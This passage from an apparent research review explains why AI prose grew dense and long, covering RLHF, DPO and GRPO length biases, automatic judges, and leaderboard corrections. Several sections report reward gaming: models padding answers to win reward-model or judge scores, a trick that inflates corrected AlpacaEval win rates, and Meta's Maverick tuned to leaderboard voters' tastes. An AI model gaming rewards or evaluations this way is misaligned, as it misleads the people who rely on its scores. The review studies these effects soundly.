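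Researchers could use existing methods to test directly whether the new style harms understanding. *EMTeC* (2024) recorded the eye movements of native English speakers as they read text from three earlier models. *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (2026) used predicted eye movements to steer a model towards easier or harder wording, then checked the results with eye tracking and readers' ratings. A similar experiment could compare a frontier model's original replies with plain rewrites that keep every fact, and test readers on the content. Until someone does this, the case that the style harms understanding rests on users' reports and on features that cause difficulty in other texts.

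### Stock phrases and overexposure

Another explanation for the complaints is that the prose is readable, but people are tired of seeing the same mannerisms everywhere. A phrase that seems lively in one email becomes irritating when it appears in ten.

Counts of repeated phrases support the premise that recent models' prose is hard to read. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports further results from the marketing firm Graphite's comparison of human and model-written articles. Claude Opus 5 used the pattern "less like a … and more like" about 105 times as often as the human writers did. GPT-6 Astra used phrases about what something is not, such as "rather than" and "not just", 12 times as often as they did, and Gemini 3.1 Pro used intensifiers such as "absolutely" and "highly" 13 times as often. Graphite sells search-marketing services, so it has a commercial interest in the subject, but it has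 published the articles and counts for others to check.

Graphite also scored writing for mannered prose, which uses metaphor and flourish where a direct statement would do. On a sample of 1,000 topics, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 2.5 times as high as the human writers, while GPT-6 Astra scored 1.2 times as high. Claude Opus 5 scored 19% higher than Opus 4. All the models received the same prompt, with no instruction to avoid known mannerisms, so the scores reflect their default style.

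The mannerisms change from one release to the next. Eleven well-known signs of AI writing, including "delve" and "landscape", became 21% to 50% weaker on average, depending on the model family, but new ones took their place. Only 45% of the signs found in GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra were common to both. An update to the study, *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026), found that the model's overall choice of words was 19% closer to human writing than that of Opus 5. Opus 5.5 still used 2,548 words, phrases and patterns at least twice as often as people do. Clark's team also found less difficult grammar in Opus 5.5 than in Opus 5.

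These counts show how often a regular reader will meet the same phrases, not how hard the phrases are to read. GPT-5.6 Sol used "in addition" 14 times as often as Astra, for example, but the phrase is easy to understand. Exposure is high, as Graphite estimated in a separate study that half of the articles now being published online are AI-generated.

The blogger cmart (2026), in *Why is Anthropic's public writing style so unlike Claude's?*, doubts that Claude's style is good prose spoiled by repetition. cmart argues that writers have had centuries to discover what readers like and did not arrive at this style, and that Anthropic's own essays and research posts do not use it either. Anthropic's writing is weaker evidence than it seems because, as cmart notes, a company may want its public statements to sound human-written, whatever it thinks of its product's prose.

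A user's review suggests that both explanations may be right, but about different models. Claude Opus 5 came first when Claire Vo, who presents the podcast *How I AI*, ran a blind test of seven models on practical work. In *My Surprising Verdict on Claude Opus 5*, Vo (2026) nevertheless describes its running commentary as miserable to read because of the hedging, apologies and adjectives. Vo found that prose verbose but legible, so the complaint is mostly about irritation, whereas Vo called Claude Fable "genuinely inscrutable".

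If overexposure is the problem, heavy users should dislike the prose most, and people who rarely use AI should find it acceptable. If the wording itself is hard, newcomers should struggle at least as much as anyone. Deng reports that newcomers to coding agents find the style surprisingly hard, and that those who learn it can understand compressed output at once. This favours the second explanation, but it is one researcher's observation about technical work and may not apply to the essays and emails in which most people meet AI writing.

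Readers who are tired of the stock phrases should rate the style poorly but still answer questions about the text correctly, while readers who find the prose hard should take longer or make more mistakes. An experiment could separate these causes by comparing style ratings and comprehension across four versions of each answer: the original, one without the stock phrases, one without the difficult grammar, and one without either. If removing the phrases improved only the ratings and simplifying the grammar improved comprehension, each explanation would account for part of the complaint.

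*AI writing has become harder to read. This is why* (Physics arXiv Blog, 2026) suggests that readers may get used to unfamiliar wording but will still be limited by working memory. If so, phrases like "calendar it" and "verified red" should become easy after enough encounters, but a long gap between a subject and its verb should still slow even people who read Claude's output every day.

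## Why does training on human preferences make answers longer?

Comparisons of Ai2's and Meta's models suggest that the dense style comes from training after pretraining. One part of that training, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), can also make answers longer. Even if raters only slightly prefer longer answers, later steps in RLHF can amplify that preference.

### From a rater's choice to a longer answer

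When a rater compares two answers, the training data records which one the rater chose, but usually not why. The rater may have chosen a longer answer because it contained more useful facts, or only because it looked more thorough.

Developers turn these choices into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking things by paired comparisons. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the probability that a rater picks A is:

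P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

The probability that a rater prefers one answer to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and if one answer leads by one point, its chance is about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model, which produces these scores, until the predicted probabilities fit the raters' choices as closely as possible.

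If raters lean towards longer answers, scores that take length into account will fit their choices better. The simplest way to write this is to add a length term:

score = quality + w × length

Here w is the number of points each unit of length earns. A real reward model outputs a single number, with no separate length term, but its scores can behave as if it had one.

The numbers below are invented. Each 100 words earns 0.3 points, and the longer answer is slightly worse.

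| Answer | Words | Quality | Length bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 100 | 2.0 | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| Long | 300 | 1.7 | 0.9 | 2.6 |

The long answer leads by 0.3 points, so the formula gives it a 57% chance of winning. On quality alone it would have a 43% chance.

The language model (called the "policy" in reinforcement learning) is then trained to get higher scores from the reward model. Suppose another 100 words of padding would lower the quality by 0.1. The length bonus is 0.3, so the score still rises by 0.2, and training reinforces the padding. A more accurate answer would also score higher, but it is much easier for a model to add a paragraph than to become more accurate. The KL penalty on drifting from the starting model slows this growth. If the penalty is weak, answers can keep getting longer until more padding would lower the quality by more than the length bonus.

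### How much of the improvement was length?

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured this effect in Llama-7B, an early Meta model that is very small by current standards and had no hidden reasoning, so all the extra text was in the visible answer. They used three sets of preferences: WebGPT, human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, upvotes on technical answers from Stack Exchange; and RLCD, conversations in which a model was told to write both a better and a worse reply.

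| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens before RLHF | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens after RLHF | 230 | 257 | 94 |
| Share of the reward gain explained by length | 98% | 47% | 73% |
| Win rate against the starting model, normal RLHF | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate against the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

The team estimated the share of the gain explained by length by sorting answers into bands 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward before and after training within each band. Any gain within a band came from something other than length, and the rest came from the model writing more answers in the longer, higher-scoring bands. The WebGPT and Stack figures are less certain because few answers from before and after training were of similar length. When a stronger KL penalty kept the lengths closer, length still explained about 85% of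 the gain on WebGPT and 44% on Stack. The Stack share may be lower because the answers were already close to the length limit, leaving the model little room to write more.

The last row of the table comes from a run with no reward model. The reward was 1 − |length / target − 1|, which is highest when an answer hits a target length, such as 156 tokens for WebGPT. Although this reward depends only on length, the resulting models won about as often as those trained on real preferences.

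The judges in these comparisons were OpenAI models standing in for people, and they may have favoured longer answers, but that can't fully explain the results. When the team took the longest of eight answers from the starting model on WebGPT, they averaged 141 tokens and won 48% of the time. Answers from the model trained only on length averaged 118 tokens and won 56%, so the training had changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty steered the model away from repetitive filler and towards more descriptive text. Without the penalty, the WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and their win rate fell to 53%.

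The preferences only slightly favoured longer answers. The longer answer was preferred in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the correlation between length and score was 0.72, 0.55 and 0.67 respectively. Singhal's team examined how the reward models learned and found that they barely separated the two answers in most pairs. The models were confident about a small number of pairs, and in most of those the longer answer was the preferred one. When they were confidently wrong, they had usually given the longer answer the higher score. Length was an easy pattern to learn, and the reward models relied on it far more than the raters had.

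### Training without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a popular alternative that trains the language model on the pairs of answers directly. It has no separate reward model, but the mathematics implies a reward for every answer:

reward = β × log(probability under the trained model / probability under the starting model)

The constant β controls how closely the trained model stays to the starting one. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm is a sum with one term per token. If each token added 0.02 to the sum (an invented figure), a 100-token answer would get 2 and a 300-token answer would get 6, before multiplying by β.

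*Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2024) argues that this sum favours length. A preferred answer contributes more terms when it is the longer of the pair, so the pair influences the model more than one in which a short, good answer beat a long one. DPO partly limits this effect by giving less weight to pairs that the model already separates by a wide margin. To test their explanation, Lu and colleagues calculated the reward from the same number of tokens in each answer, sampling at random from the longer one. As the explanation predicts, the resulting models were less verbose than those trained with ordinary DPO. They also did better on benchmarks.

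Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) reach a different explanation in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*. They conclude that DPO-trained models moved to answer lengths that the data did not cover, where no human choice had corrected the reward. In their two datasets, the preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones (80 tokens against 76 for conversations, and 38 against 35 for summaries), yet the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. The implied reward hardly varied with length on the datasets' answers, but length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in reward on the trained models' answers.

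The two explanations are compatible. A trained model's answers consist largely of tokens that training has made more likely, so each token adds to the sum on average, and longer answers tend to have larger sums. This could account for some of the link between length and reward that Park's team found.

The extra length was not needed for quality in these experiments. When Park and colleagues added a length penalty, the answers became much shorter, but their win rates, judged by GPT-4, did not change significantly. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports that another change to the method made answers 10% to 40% shorter and improved performance.

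### Why people choose longer answers

A longer answer is more likely to include what the rater was looking for. Raters can also skim both answers, pick one and move on, so length inconveniences them less than it does someone who needs to find information in the text.

However, not everyone prefers longer answers for every task. *Feedback Forensics* (Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2025) analysed 10,000 English conversations from Chatbot Arena, the voting site now called Arena. An AI model judged which of the two answers showed more of a given trait, and the team compared those judgements with the votes. The resulting scores range from −1 to 1 and are positive for traits that voters favoured.

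| Trait | All conversations | Songwriting | CVs and cover letters | Professional emails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More verbose | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.16 | −0.03 |
| More concise | −0.09 | −0.12 | −0.06 | 0.10 |

Across all conversations, verbosity had a slightly stronger link with winning than factual correctness (0.16 against 0.11), possibly because voters can see length at a glance but have to check facts. For emails, though, which the user has to send to someone else, voters favoured the more concise version.

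A second dataset, MultiPref, fits that idea. Verbosity scored 0.30 and 0.32 in two sets of expert judgements, and 0.37 in both sets of non-expert judgements. People who know less about a subject are less able to check an answer and may rely more on how thorough it looks. But the difference is small, and experts also favoured longer answers.

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024) varied the length of models' explanations and asked people how confident they were that the answers were correct. Longer explanations raised people's confidence but did not make them any better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. A rater choosing between two answers may likewise trust the longer one more just because it is longer.

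*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) found a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. Twenty-eight people predicted how GPT-4 would answer follow-up questions, first without its explanations and then with them. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%. The study didn't compare longer explanations with shorter ones, so it is only indirect evidence about length.

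Raters can even put length ahead of correctness. In *Style Over Substance* (2025), they rated answers with factual errors higher than answers that were too short.

Some of the preference for long or lively answers may be legitimate. A textbook chapter published by Manning argues that style is valuable in itself, and that users would benefit even if RLHF only made models more fun to use. This argument is more convincing when people enjoy reading a long answer than when its length makes them trust it more.

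### Length bias in automatic judges

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often use a language model as the judge. These judges also favour longer answers. In the MultiPref data, GPT-4 Turbo's choices had a verbosity score of 0.38, slightly higher than any human group's.

Results from AlpacaEval, a widely used automatic test, show how much this can matter. The test gives a model 805 instructions, and GPT-4 Turbo compares each answer with a baseline answer, also written by GPT-4 Turbo. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) ran the test on the same models, adding a request either to be concise or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each model won, before and after a correction for length.

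| Model | Concise | Concise, corrected | No request | No request, corrected | Detailed | Detailed, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 15.8 | 9.2 | 19.3 | 12.8 | 22.0 |

One added sentence moved GPT-4 Turbo's uncorrected win rate by more than 40 points, although the underlying model was the same.

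The correction is a regression, a statistical method for separating several influences on one result. It models the evaluated model's lead over the baseline, in the Bradley–Terry sense, as a sum of three parts:

lead = difference between the models + effect of length + effect of the instruction

The length part depends on how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's. It levels off for large differences, so going from 2,000 extra words to 3,000 changes little. The last part accounts for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others. After fitting all three parts to the judge's decisions, Dubois and colleagues set the length part to zero and recalculated the win rate. The result estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

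The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were little more than half as long as GPT-4 Turbo's, rose 20 places in the ranking, and its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. Claude 3 Opus rose five places. The biggest falls were among open models trained on preferences, including a version of Mistral that the company Snorkel tuned with DPO, which dropped eight places. Dubois and colleagues think this is consistent with developers of open models having exploited the judge's preference for longer answers.

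The corrected ranking also agreed better with the human votes on Chatbot Arena, with a correlation of 0.98 instead of 0.94, though the improvement falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). The closer agreement suggests that the automatic judge had favoured longer answers more than the human voters did. Because the voters favoured longer answers too, the corrected scores may still have some length bias.

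The correction adjusts for length whether the extra text is padding or useful detail. After correction, GPT-4 Turbo's concise answers still had a win rate of only 41.9% against its normal ones, perhaps because they left out useful detail or because some length bias remained. Developers can also exploit the correction. When Dubois's team cut most of a GPT-4 model's answers to a few characters and kept its best ones whole, a simple version of the correction raised the model's win rate from 3.7% to 25.9%. An added safeguard reduced that to 12.2%.

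A preference for longer answers is one of several stylistic biases in language models used as judges. Feuer et al. (2025), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that these judges prioritized style over factual accuracy and safety, and that their preferences did not correlate with separate measures of knowledge or instruction following.

### Style control on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena turns its votes into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry formula, using one score per model. In August 2024, LMSYS's *Does style matter?* introduced a correction called style control. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, describes the method, which adds four differences between the two answers to the formula: length in tokens, and the numbers of headings, lists and pieces of bold text.

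The length difference is relative:

length difference = (tokens in A − tokens in B) / (tokens in A + tokens in B)

The length feature is the difference between the two answers' token counts divided by their sum. A 20-token gap therefore gives 0.33 when the answers have 40 and 20 tokens, but only 0.02 when they have 520 and 500. The regression estimates a score for each model and, at the same time, how much each style feature helps an answer win. It uses a single length effect for all models, whereas AlpacaEval's correction estimates a separate one for each.

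Length had the largest effect of the four features. With style control on, GPT-4o mini and Grok-2 mini, two smaller models from OpenAI and xAI, dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place and Llama 3.1 405B reached third.

Li and colleagues warn that the votes are observational: nobody assigned lengths to answers at random. Writing out the steps of a difficult problem, for example, can make an answer both longer and better, so style control may remove credit that the model deserves. A randomised trial comparing longer and shorter versions of the same answer would give a firmer estimate.

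Leaderboards have since extended these controls. Chen, Chiang and colleagues, in *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, added emoji and emotional tone to Arena's regression. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a rival leaderboard that adjusts for length, formatting and loading time.

### The experimental Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta released an open model called Llama 4 Maverick. Its announcement, quoted in Willison's *Llama 4*, gave a Chatbot Arena score of 1417 for "an experimental chat version". This was a different model from the one people could download. The experimental version ranked second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to DeepLearning.AI's *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*.

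LMArena, which then ran the leaderboard, published the prompts, answers and votes from more than 2,000 of the experimental model's comparisons. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the model's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. LMArena said in a statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, that Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", and announced a change to its own policies.

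LMArena then added the downloadable version, which ranked much lower. Techedt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* quotes a user who found it in 32nd place. The gap shows that a developer can raise a model's leaderboard rank by tuning it to voters' tastes. Longer answers were part of the tuned style, but the gap can't be attributed to length alone, because the two versions also differed in formatting and tone, and possibly in ways that Meta did not describe.

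### Do newer reward models still favour length?

Most of the evidence that reward models strongly favour length comes from models built in 2023 and 2024. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) compared OpenAssistant's DeBERTa model from 2023 with four newer models at or near the top of a public ranking of reward models.

The main test used school maths problems, each with a correct answer of about 171 words, a padded version of that answer of about 477 words, and an incorrect answer of about 184 words. It measured how often each reward model scored each version of the correct answer above the incorrect one. A reward model with no length bias would do equally well with both versions.

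| Reward model | Correct answer at normal length | Padded correct answer | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |

DeBERTa could not tell correct from incorrect answers of similar length, and seemed to succeed with padded answers only because they were long. The four newer models could tell them apart but gave padded answers lower scores. Fein and colleagues attribute this to the developers selecting training data to remove the preference for length and overcorrecting. Some of the lower scores may be fair, since a small language model wrote the padding and may have made the explanations worse.

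The newer models favour short answers only in some tests. The next table gives the correlation between length and reward in three other tests. A positive number means longer answers tended to score higher.

| Reward model | Across many different prompts | Among answers to the same open-ended prompt | Among answers to the same maths problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (2023) | 0.61 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
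| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.47 | 0.09 | −0.02 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.30 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.37 | −0.06 | 0.03 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.27 | 0.13 | 0.02 |

Across different prompts, all five reward models gave higher scores to longer answers, but this could happen if prompts that need long answers also tend to get higher scores. Comparisons among answers to the same prompt are a better guide to what a model would learn, because only the answer changes. In those comparisons, the correlations between length and score run from −0.06 to 0.13 for the newer reward models, while Singhal's team found 0.55 to 0.72 in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and answers, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but the newer models favor longer answers much less.

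Preference training does not always lengthen answers. Singhal and colleagues removed pairs from the Stack data until longer and shorter answers were preferred equally often at each difference in length. After the model was trained on the balanced data, its answers averaged 148 tokens, down from 203 before RLHF. They won 57% of comparisons with answers from the normal RLHF run. The same approach was less successful on RLCD, where the reward model still gave longer answers higher scores and answers grew from 59 to 82 tokens.

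How far this applies to current commercial models is unknown, because Fein and colleagues tested reward models but did not train language models on them, and the leading companies do not publish their reward models. Better reward models could be one reason why answers from some developers' models became shorter in YapBench, but the benchmark does not include information about how the models were trained.

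Overcorrecting for length bias can also make a reward model less accurate. In the maths test, AllenAI's reward model scored the wrong answer above the padded correct one 44% of the time, compared with 19% when the correct answer was its normal length. A language model trained on such scores could learn to leave out explanation even when the reader needs it.

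## Why does training on checkable answers make reasoning longer?

Models often reason at greater length as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) goes on, even though a program checks only the result and extra length earns no reward by itself. In RLHF, by contrast, longer answers can earn more reward because people prefer them and reward models score them higher.

There are two possible causes. Longer reasoning may solve more problems, so training reinforces it. The formula that turns rewards into changes in the model may also favour long text by accident, whether or not it helps. Both can operate in the same training run.

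### The growth of reasoning in DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The best-known example is R1-Zero, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained it directly from a pretrained base model, without first showing it example answers (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025, *DeepSeek-R1*). For each problem, the model wrote 16 responses. Each response could earn one reward for a correct result and another for putting the reasoning between the required tags, and neither reward depended on length.

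Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a US mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its average response grew steadily longer over the same period. Almost all of the added text was reasoning, because R1-Zero's visible answer contained only the final result.

Guo and colleagues concluded that the model was learning to solve problems with more "thinking time", which led it to check its work and try alternative approaches. They also reported an "aha moment", when the word "wait" suddenly became more common in the reasoning. In one sample, the model broke off a derivation, wrote "Wait, wait. Wait." and started again. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*, the team later toned down the human-like language in its descriptions after comments from peer reviewers.

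Part of the growth in response length had a cause outside the model, although DeepSeek's paper attributes all of it to the model's own adaptation. At step 8,200 the team raised the maximum response length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both length and accuracy jumped. A response cut off before its final answer can't earn the accuracy reward, so the old limit had probably stopped some reasoning that would have succeeded. The jump is good evidence that extra length helped on some problems, but it doesn't show that all the length was useful. Guo and colleagues say the finished R1 model still reasoned too much on simple questions.

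The "aha moment" is weaker evidence. Within days of R1-Zero's release, several projects repeated the training on much smaller models and reported the same moment, usually along with longer responses. *There May Not be Aha Moment in R1-Zero-like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used those projects' settings and found aha moments before reinforcement learning had begun. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a longer study by the same team, also found them in DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which DeepSeek made R1-Zero. On school competition problems, the base model already wrote "Aha!" and "Wait, I'm overthinking." Reinforcement learning made such passages more frequent, but responses that contained them were not necessarily more accurate.

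### How GRPO weights each token

DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to one problem, and each gets a reward, for example 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. GRPO then calculates how much better or worse each answer did than the rest of its group:

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

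If half the answers are right, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right answer has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Training changes the model so as to increase the following quantity:

objective = average over the answers of [(1 / answer length) × sum over its tokens of (advantage × probability ratio)]

The probability ratio is a token's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. Training increases the objective by making the tokens of right answers more likely and those of wrong answers less likely. The full formula also limits how far one update can move the ratio and may include a KL penalty.

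The term "1 / answer length" turns a sum into an average, so the weight on each token is the advantage divided by the length of the answer.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight on each token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong, short | 100 | −1 | −0.01 |
| Wrong, long | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |
| Right, short | 100 | +1 | +0.01 |
| Right, long | 1,000 | +1 | +0.001 |

Suppose a model can either state its result or write "wait" and continue for another 900 tokens. If both paths end in a wrong answer, training discourages the first token of the short path ten times as strongly as the first token of the long one. This makes the long path more likely relative to the short one, even though both were wrong.

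The effect reverses when both paths reach the right answer: training encourages the short one ten times as strongly as the long one. The division therefore makes wrong answers longer and right answers shorter. The average length can rise or fall, depending on the problems and how often the model solves them.

Liu and colleagues, who identified this bias, argue that it may explain part of the growth seen in R1-Zero. That is uncertain because the formula in DeepSeek's paper treats each answer as a whole and does not divide by length. If DeepSeek's code matched that formula, the bias cannot have contributed.

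However, code does not always match the formula. Liu and colleagues checked five open-source implementations of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm that GRPO was meant to simplify. All five divided by response length, although the standard PPO formula does not. The team suspects that programmers carried this over from pretraining, where text comes in blocks of equal length and dividing by that length introduces no bias.

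### Removing the length term

Liu and colleagues proposed a corrected version, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right"). It divides every answer by the same constant, such as the maximum allowed length, so a token in a wrong answer gets the same penalty whether the answer has 100 tokens or 1,000. It also stops dividing by the standard deviation, a step that gives extra weight to problems the model almost always or almost never solves.

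The team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model from Alibaba, on competition maths with both ordinary GRPO and Dr. GRPO. At first, responses grew longer under both as the model earned more reward. Since Dr. GRPO has no length term, this early growth suggests that some of the extra reasoning was useful. Later, responses under ordinary GRPO kept getting longer even after the reward had nearly stopped improving, while Dr. GRPO limited this growth.

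On five maths benchmarks, Dr. GRPO made wrong answers substantially shorter while accuracy stayed about the same. In a separate run, a 7-billion-parameter model trained with Dr. GRPO scored 43.3% on the 2024 AIME, a record at the time for a model of its size, so the length term was evidently not needed for good results.

Because Dr. GRPO removes two terms at once, some of the difference could come from the new weighting of easy and hard problems. But the largest change was in the length of wrong answers, as expected if the bias were the cause.

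The bias could also distort other comparisons between training methods. It should favour short responses when a model trains only on right answers, and long responses when it trains only on wrong ones. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) compared these two kinds of training, then repeated the comparison with Liu and colleagues' corrected version of GRPO. The pattern in performance was the same, so the length bias had not caused it.

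A small measurement also fits the predicted effect on wrong answers. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *R2PO*, compared answers to the first 100 problems of GSM8K, a test of school-level word problems, from early and late in GRPO training. They also tested their own method, R2PO, which adds a small module during training to vary the model's practice answers, then removes it. The table gives average lengths in tokens.

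| | GRPO after 100 steps | GRPO late in training | R2PO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 212 | 212 | 204 |
| Wrong answers | 281 | 295 | 282 |

Under GRPO, wrong answers became 5% longer, while right answers stayed the same length instead of shrinking. R2PO's formula also divides by length, but its wrong answers did not grow, so dividing by length does not always make wrong answers longer.

The sample of wrong answers is too small to support a firm conclusion. After GRPO, both models in the study solved more than 80% of the full GSM8K test, so the average for wrong answers is probably based on 20 answers or fewer. The problems that a model still gets wrong late in training may also be harder, and harder problems tend to need more text.

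### Longer responses when every answer is wrong

Fatemi, Rafiee and colleagues (2025), in *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether responses would grow even if longer reasoning never succeeded. They trained a small reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, on four olympiad problems that it had failed to solve in extensive sampling. Every response earned the same reward, −0.5, yet responses still became longer. Rewards for correct answers cannot explain this growth, because the model never produced a correct answer.

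This experiment used PPO, which relies on a second model to predict the final reward at each token. In PPO the influence of the final reward fades for tokens further from the end, at a rate set by a number called λ (lambda). With the common setting of 0.95, the influence falls by 5% with each step back. Added up over a long response, it comes to about 20 times the influence on the last token, however long the response is. The code then averages this total over all the tokens. If the second model's predictions are left out, the average penalty for a reward of −0.5 is roughly:

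average penalty = (0.5 × 20) / length

The penalty is then 0.01 for a response of 1,000 tokens and 0.001 for one of 10,000, so a model that cannot find the right answer can still reduce its penalty by writing more.

This explanation applies only when λ is below 1. If λ is 1, the influence does not fade, and the calculation no longer favours a longer wrong response. Fatemi and colleagues advise against that setting because they expect it to make training unstable, but Guo and colleagues found that PPO did considerably better on a maths task with λ at 1 than at 0.95. Developers who set λ to 1 would avoid this particular pressure towards length.

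GRPO had the opposite effect on unsolvable problems in Fatemi and colleagues' test, where responses shrank to fewer than 80 tokens. When every answer in a group is wrong, every reward equals the group's average, so all the advantages are zero and only the KL penalty is left. Responses probably shrank because shorter ones incur a smaller KL penalty. Under GRPO, a wrong answer can therefore make responses longer only if the model solves the same problem in at least one other attempt in the group.

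Fatemi and colleagues also dispute Liu and colleagues' explanation for GRPO. They point out that a longer answer spreads the penalty over more tokens but also has more tokens to add up. In the example above, 1,000 tokens at −0.001 and 100 tokens at −0.01 both total −1. They focus instead on the token that ends the response. When an answer is wrong, training makes that token less likely at that point, so the model tends to continue past where it stopped before. When an answer is right, training makes stopping there more likely.

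Both accounts predict longer wrong answers, and both mechanisms may contribute. Wrong answers were much shorter under Dr. GRPO, which changes how the formula divides by length. This suggests that the division matters too, since changing it should have made little difference if the ending token were the whole explanation.

The same study found that responses became shorter as accuracy improved, with both PPO and GRPO. The team trained the small model on three sets of four AIME problems, which it initially solved 37.5%, 25% and 16% of the time. The team then used PPO to train two models on eight maths problems and tested them on problems they had not seen.

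| Model and test | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 84.2% | 81.0% | 4,842 | 1,965 |
| 1.5 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 32.5% | 30.0% | 12,104 | 6,752 |
| 7 billion parameters, MATH-500 | 92.9% | 90.3% | 3,718 | 2,041 |
| 7 billion parameters, AIME 2024 | 53.3% | 51.7% | 10,510 | 6,632 |

Responses became 37% to 59% shorter, and accuracy fell by about two to three points. Most of the removed text was therefore unnecessary for these problems, though some of it may have been needed. Fatemi and colleagues chose the model versions that gave the shortest responses with reasonable accuracy, and they say that other versions were more accurate.

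The models in the table already wrote thousands of tokens per problem before the extra training, while R1-Zero started from a base model that had not yet learned to reason at length. This may explain why accuracy and length rose together in R1-Zero but not in these models. A model may need to write more before it can solve hard problems, and later be able to drop much of what it added.

Fatemi and colleagues suggest how the two causes could be connected. Early in training, most answers to hard problems are wrong, and the penalties push the model to write more. Sometimes a longer response reaches the right result, and training then reinforces it. Length could therefore begin as a side effect of the formula and later become useful. R1-Zero's growth curve cannot confirm this, because it would look much the same if longer reasoning had produced more correct answers from the start.

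### Leaving out easy problems

The choice of training problems can also push length up. When a model gets every answer in a group right, GRPO's advantages are all zero, just as they are when every answer is wrong. The model learns nothing from such a problem, so developers usually remove easy problems before training to save computing time. The remaining problems take more reasoning to solve. Since the model earns its rewards mainly for long responses, it may learn to write at length on simple questions too.

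Bounhar, Abdine and colleagues (2025), in *Shorter but not Worse*, tried the opposite approach with Alibaba's Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507. They removed only the problems that the model solved in all 16 attempts, and included a large share of moderately easy ones. A problem that the model solves in 14 of 16 attempts still produces a training signal, and its correct answers tend to be short. They then trained the model on harder problems in a second stage. Both stages capped responses at 16,384 tokens, and the reward depended only on whether the result was correct.

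| Test | Accuracy: original | After stage 1 | After stage 2 | Tokens: original | After stage 1 | After stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 73.3% | 60.0% | 70.0% | 21,090 | 10,604 | 9,368 |
| MATH-500 | 97.6% | 95.0% | 95.2% | 5,466 | 3,575 | 3,162 |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 67.2% | 63.6% | 70.2% | 8,882 | 6,926 | 6,290 |
| GSM-Plus (school maths) | 89.1% | 89.2% | 89.0% | 1,792 | 2,124 | 1,893 |

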